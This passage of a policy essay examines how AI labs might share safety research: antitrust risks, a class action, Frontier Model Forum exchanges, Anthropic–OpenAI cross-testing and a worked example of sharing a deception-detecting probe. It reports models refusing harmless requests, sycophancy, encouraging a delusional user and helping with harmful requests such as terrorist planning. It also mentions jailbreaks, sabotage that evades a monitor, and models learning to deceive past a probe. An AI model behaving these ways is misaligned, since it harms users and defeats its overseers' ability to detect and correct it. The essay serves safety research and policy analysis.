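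These facts are not conclusive either, because legal advice is confidential and an exchange that nobody proposes leaves no record. Smaller labs may also be more cautious than OpenAI or Google because they cannot afford a long lawsuit. The clearest example of antitrust law stopping competitors from sharing safety research is still the decree in the American smog case, which came after the government accused the car makers of misusing their cooperation.

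Labs that want an exemption could provide better evidence by publishing how many exchanges their lawyers had stopped and what type of result each involved, without revealing the results. Agency guidance would probably solve the problem if most of these exchanges concerned tests, methods and incident reports, but if they concerned release schedules, the law would be working as intended.

### Who can still sue

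Agency guidance and business review letters describe what an agency intends to do. They don't change the law or take away anyone else's right to sue. If a state or a private party sues, the court decides independently whether there was a violation. According to Mondaq, a judge may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

The Live Nation case shows how little one enforcer's decision binds another. The Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company in 2026, but a group of states continued theirs. In April, a federal jury found that the company had broken the law, according to Semafor.

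| Source of protection | Justice Department and FTC | States | Private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA notification | Can sue under the rule of reason | Can recover only actual damages | Can recover only actual damages |
| Business review letter | The department is unlikely to sue, but the FTC is not bound | Can sue | Can seek triple damages |
| Joint agency guidance | Unlikely to sue over conduct that follows it | Can sue | Can seek triple damages |
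| CISA 2015 | Cannot sue over a covered exchange | Generally cannot sue over a covered exchange | Cannot sue over a covered exchange |
| Draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act | Could ask a court to stop the exchange | Could not use federal antitrust law | Could not use federal antitrust law |

A letter and a notification work well together because the letter reduces the chance of a federal case and the notification limits what other plaintiffs can recover. Neither binds the European Commission, though companies can ask it for informal guidance on new legal questions.

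### The class action over the alleged slowdown

Private plaintiffs have already sued the leading labs. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a complaint in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

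The plaintiffs rely mainly on the public responses to the essay. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with it on the day it appeared. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called for governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

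The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. This concession is sensible because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law generally does not punish competitors for jointly petitioning the government.

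The case seems to be at an early stage, and news outlets have reported no ruling. The plaintiffs will first have to show that the companies made an agreement. Under *Twombly*, showing that several executives reached the same view is not enough, and a public reply that supports an idea is not necessarily a promise to carry it out. But the replies were unusually direct, and the court may want to know what the companies said to each other in private. The plaintiffs would then have to show that development slowed and that subscribers received less for their money as a result.

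A plaintiff challenging the sharing of safety results would have to allege a different harm from the one in the present complaint. A subscriber whose model becomes less deceptive because OpenAI learned a method from Anthropic has lost nothing obvious, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the exchange reduced research, excluded a competitor or helped the labs coordinate their plans. A notified research venture would then face only actual damages. Notification would not help with the present complaint, because the NCRPA excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

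The class action could still affect labs that exchange only research. The plaintiffs' lawyers may ask for records of meetings between the companies, and a safety exchange would give them many more meetings to examine. Notes of engineers discussing a test for deception will help the labs, but if the notes also show someone asking when a rival plans to release its next model, the plaintiffs may cite the exchange as the place where the companies made their agreement. Labs should therefore keep an agenda and a record of each meeting, and discuss the pace of development only in separate meetings with antitrust lawyers present.

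## Carrying out the exchange

After a lab has checked a safety result, decided which parts to release and settled the legal questions, it still has to get the result to its rivals in a form they can use. It can publish the result, send it through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), or share it directly with one other lab. A planned standards body and an accord with the White House also bring the companies together, but neither obliges them to share research.

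### Open publication

A lab can publish its results without a partner, contract or intermediary, and the publication can include a complete method. For example, any lab can download the software that runs Chen and colleagues' agents and use it on its own models.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that companies do a significant share of misalignment testing internally and publish that work late or not at all. A lab that does publish rarely learns how others used its results. If a rival can't reproduce a method because the paper omits a setting, the rival may give up without telling the lab about the omission.

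The FMF has tried to get published findings to other companies faster. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the FMF helped notify researchers in the same field at other member companies.

### The FMF's information-sharing agreement

The main private channel dates from March 2025, when all the FMF's members signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can exchange:

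- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting without human control.

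Only members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) can take part so far. Recipients may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The FMF runs a confidential system meant to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum also used it to develop datasets and guidance for handling dual-use prompts, which are biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It planned to try the arrangement with frontier companies outside the Forum.

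In May, the FMF added that the exchanges had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. That is plausible, since a lab can test a jailbreak shared by a rival on its own model within minutes. But the FMF has not published the number of exchanges or an example that outsiders could check. It also has not published how much each member contributed, so one company could have supplied nearly everything.

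It is less clear whether the agreement covers research methods, because all three categories describe dangers and a training method is a remedy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that shared information must relate to one of the three categories. It also lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, model evaluations and the creation of training data to fix known safety gaps. A lab that receives a jailbreak may therefore use it to develop a new defence, but the list doesn't widen what members can send.

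The members seem to read the categories fairly generously, because a safety protocol is also a remedy. A method for catching agents that conceal a break-in would probably qualify, since it relates to hacking and to acting without human control. A general method for making chatbots more honest would be hard to fit into the categories. Because the agreement is voluntary, a member can withhold even a result that clearly qualifies.

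The FMF keeps the scope narrow to connect the teams that work on a particular danger and to spare them "low-value noise", meaning information that arrives without context or clear relevance. A narrow scope matters even more for AI-generated results, because a lab whose agents produce hundreds of methods could send its rivals more than they can review.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

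In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. To reduce the chance of misunderstandings, they exchanged the results before publishing them in August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its main tool was an agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to comply with any request. The agent played the user in invented scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. For the misuse scores, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns for each model and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging.

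Bowman and colleagues found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, though o4-mini did worse on some measures, such as cooperating with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In some conversations, models that had first urged an apparently delusional user to seek help later encouraged the delusion. o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests, doing so in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

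OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models in return. In its hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were often unhelpful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. A company that had tested only its own models could easily have assumed that its own balance between caution and helpfulness was normal.

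Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models had improved its tools. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it released that August, was much less prone to sycophancy and hallucination. The exercise probably contributed little to this improvement, because GPT-5 came out only about a month after the testing ended.

The comparison had several weaknesses. Anthropic could not see the OpenAI models' private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because that model did not work with Anthropic's tools. The scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so Anthropic treated only clear differences between models as meaningful. Both companies relaxed some external safety filters for the tests, so customers of ChatGPT or Claude might not have seen the same behaviour.

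Cross-testing mainly passes on findings, which is the more important limit for labs that want to exchange research. A lab can run a secret test on a rival's model and report the failures without handing over the test. The rival then knows what is wrong but has to develop its own way to measure and fix it. Anthropic reduced this problem by working to release several of its tests publicly, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether an agent can sabotage a task without a monitor detecting it.

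The two companies do not appear to have announced a second round. METR's early 2026 study of the risks from agents inside four companies went further in covering more than public models, but an outsider did the testing. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were among ten AI companies that signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

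### Sharing information about model copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together through the FMF against Chinese companies that copied their models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The labs call the copying "adversarial distillation" because they also use distillation legitimately on their own models.

AI labs have reason to warn each other about companies that try to copy their models. Such a company has to send a model huge numbers of questions, often through many accounts. If Anthropic blocks those accounts, the company can move to OpenAI, which may need weeks to notice the same pattern. A warning from Anthropic saves OpenAI that time. It also benefits Anthropic, because a copier that loses access to OpenAI's models becomes a weaker competitor to both labs.

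Chris Meserole, who directs the FMF, told a congressional subcommittee that distillation also raises a safety concern because it transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the copier then releases its model openly, he said, criminals can use those capabilities without any safeguards. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable.

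The labs lose little by sharing information about attackers. A list of suspicious accounts reveals nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude, whereas a training method might. Their readiness to cooperate here therefore does not prove that only commercial incentives keep them from sharing research. The case would be better evidence about incentives if the labs had shared something they had more to lose by disclosing.

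### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made in July 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal as an industry-funded organisation under federal oversight that would begin with voluntary reviews of models before release, which could later become a condition of entering the market. Hassabis modelled the organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

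The plan no longer includes federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so the three companies decided to go ahead on their own.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditors. The founders had not decided who could join, or whether SAFA should also test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of this testing. They did not expect the first reviews to include Meta or many developers of open-source models.

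None of these functions requires a lab to share research. The incident rules come closest, but a lab can report that an agent broke into a server without sharing a way to prevent it. SAFA could still make research easier to exchange, because a common format for tests would let one lab reproduce another's result with less work. Hassabis also wanted substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for technical staff and computing power. This would make SAFA a kind of pooled fund, though it would spend more on testing than on new research.

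SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It concerns how each company controls its own models. Mascellino describes four layers that each company should have: controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

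Reports therefore go up within a company, not to its competitors, and an auditor who finds a serious flaw at one lab has no duty under the Accord to warn the others. The Accord's most relevant provision for sharing is its promise of regular meetings on safety standards. A company could present a safety method at one of these meetings, but it could also attend them all and contribute nothing.

The Accord also lets each company choose how it will be assessed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. If the companies' auditors use different tests, their findings will be hard to compare, and a lab will find it harder to tell whether a rival has solved a problem that the lab still has.

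CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. The milestones did not include sharing research.

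The Accord and the FMF have only four companies in common. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting where Trump unveiled the Accord but did not sign it. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the FMF, while Nvidia and xAI, which signed the Accord, do not. Labs that want one exchange for all the leading American developers would have to expand one of the two groups.

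### Whether these bodies favour incumbents

Critics fear that the largest labs will write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He objected to who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, but did not dispute that AI needs them. Cohere later signed the Paris call.

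The labs have a commercial motive. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the publication that many of the labs' safety concerns were genuine, but the companies were also commercially vulnerable.

Secrecy makes the suspicion worse, and companies cannot easily prepare for rules they have not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August about the rules for frontier models, and smaller labs' dissatisfaction with how the government kept those rules private.

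Defenders of self-regulation often cite the nuclear industry. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the whole American industry, although only one plant had failed. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, the companies responded within months by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at all their plants. On this view, the large labs cooperate because an accident at any of them could ruin the rest, and their cooperation doesn't depend on a plan to exclude anyone.

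The comparison is useful, but it overstates how readily AI labs would cooperate. Most American nuclear operators were utilities with their own territories, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. They also answered to a federal regulator that could shut down a plant, while SAFA would start without such a regulator.

Both sides have a point, and the strength of the objection depends on what a body does. If SAFA certifies auditors and customers start to insist on certified models, its founders will have power over who can sell. As with an antitrust exemption, the objection is much weaker if outsiders also get the safety methods. The FMF does not fully meet this condition. Its members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which rules out most start-ups, and its plan to share with non-members begins with other frontier companies.

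### A worked exchange: choosing the channel

Suppose lab A's agents have developed a probe for detecting deception, and lab A wants to send it to rivals B, C, D and E. The probe is a small program that reads the numbers passing between a model's layers and estimates whether the model is stating something it represents internally as false. On an open model, the probe catches 80% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones.

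| Channel | What has passed through it | Whether it suits the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Tests, software, findings and complete methods | Yes, but lab A may not learn whether it works elsewhere |
| FMF agreement | Jailbreaks, vulnerabilities and safety protocols | Only if deception counts as a capability of concern |
| Cross-testing | Findings about public models | No, because a probe needs access to a model's internals |
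| SAFA | Nothing yet | No, unless its founders add research to its functions |
| White House Accord | Talks about carrying out its terms | Only for a general discussion |

The best choice is probably the FMF's existing system, followed by publication. The five labs would first sign a short addition to the agreement, creating a fourth category for safety methods and the tests that support them. The permitted uses would need little change because they already include safety research. The labs would also notify the government of the venture to limit possible damages.

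### The package

Lab A sends six things:

1. A two-page summary of the claim, the conditions under which lab A tested it, and any known failures.
2. Code that runs on the open model with public tools.
3. A dataset of 3,000 invented questions, with a note of which AI models helped to write them and written permission to train probes on them.
4. The exact settings and the score that a recipient should get on the open model.
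5. A list of all 600 methods that the agents tried, with their scores.
6. The name of a researcher who will answer questions.

The expected score is easy to forget, but it saves a lot of work. If lab B gets the expected 80% on the open model but a poor score on its own model, it knows that it installed the probe correctly and that the problem lies in the difference between the models. Without the expected score, it would also have to consider whether it had installed the probe incorrectly.

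Lab A leaves out the transcripts of its agents' work and everything about its unreleased models. It also warns that penalising a model whenever the probe detects deception may teach the model to deceive in ways that the probe misses. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning led to a similar problem. Lab A should give this warning as advice and not as a condition, because an agreement that limits how rivals train their models would attract antitrust scrutiny.

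### The intermediary and the rules of access

The FMF can deliver the package but should not judge its quality, because the member companies control the FMF. The labs therefore hire an independent tester. It runs the code, tries the probe on 500 questions that lab A has never seen, removes any release dates left in the package and attaches its results. If a setting is missing, the tester finds out before four teams each waste time on the problem.

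All four rivals get the package on the same day. At each lab, only named safety and security researchers may open it until lab A publishes, and they may use it only for the purposes the agreement allows. Every lab may still ignore the probe, continue its own research and publish what it finds, including unfavourable results.

The timetable is short because a method loses value as models change. Lab A has 15 days after its last check to clear the package, and the tester has seven. The recipients report their first results 30 days after delivery. After 90 days, they report whether they are using the probe, and lab A publishes the method for everyone else.

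### What the four rivals do with it

Lab B installs the probe on its own model, where it catches 60% of deceptive answers and still wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. In a safety test with 500 deceptive and 500 honest answers, the probe flags 300 deceptive answers and 10 honest ones, so about 97% of its warnings are correct. Lab B adds the probe to the tests it runs before each release.

Lab B decides against using the probe to monitor customers' conversations. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in those conversations, a million answers will include 1,000 deceptive ones, and the probe will catch 600 of them. But it will also flag nearly 20,000 honest answers, so only about 3% of its warnings will be correct. Lab B could not have worked this out if lab A had reported only how many deceptive answers the probe caught.

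At lab C, the probe catches 35% at first. The lab's researchers ask lab A's contact for help and learn that the probe reads a middle layer of the network. When they move it to a later layer, it catches 70%, and they send this improvement to the other labs through the intermediary.

Lab D cannot run the probe on its own model because the code relies on a tool that doesn't work with the lab's internal software. Lab E confirms that it received the package but sends no further communication.

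### The record and the signs of failure

The intermediary logs when lab A finished the result and when each rival received it. It also logs each rival's version, questions and score, and whether the rival used the method. The log leaves out product plans and customers' data. Once a year, the intermediary publishes totals that do not identify the labs, so outsiders can see whether the exchange is active without learning which labs are behind.

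| Sign of failure | What the log shows | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Results regularly take more than 22 days to reach the recipients | Lawyers review every package from scratch | Approve a standard package in advance |
| Unusable detail | Recipients cannot reproduce the expected score or run the code on their own models | Missing settings or dependence on one company's software | Have the tester try the code on a second system before delivery |
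| No adoption | Recipients reproduce the score but do not use the method | The method is too weak or addresses a problem they do not have | Let recipients say which problems they want help with |
| One-way flow | One lab sends most of the results for a year | Free riding, or a real difference in how much research the labs do | Tie early access to each lab's research effort |

Lab D's trouble suggests that the details it received weren't usable, and one engineer's time may be enough to fix that. Lab E's silence is harder to interpret. The lab may already have better probes, or its safety team may be too busy to try this one. The intermediary should ask Lab E which it is before anyone concludes that the exchange has failed. If Lab E does have something better, that would be useful for the other labs to know.

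Results may also flow mostly one way, perhaps only because Lab A has more agents at work than the others. It is better for each lab to promise a minimum amount of safety research, which an outside accountant can check, than a quota of results, which a company can easily meet by having its agents write up trivial findings. A lab that breaks this promise would lose early access and have to wait for publication, which is a mild penalty with a 90-day delay. The labs should not apply this penalty to urgent vulnerabilities, since an unwarned lab could cause an accident that hurts all five.
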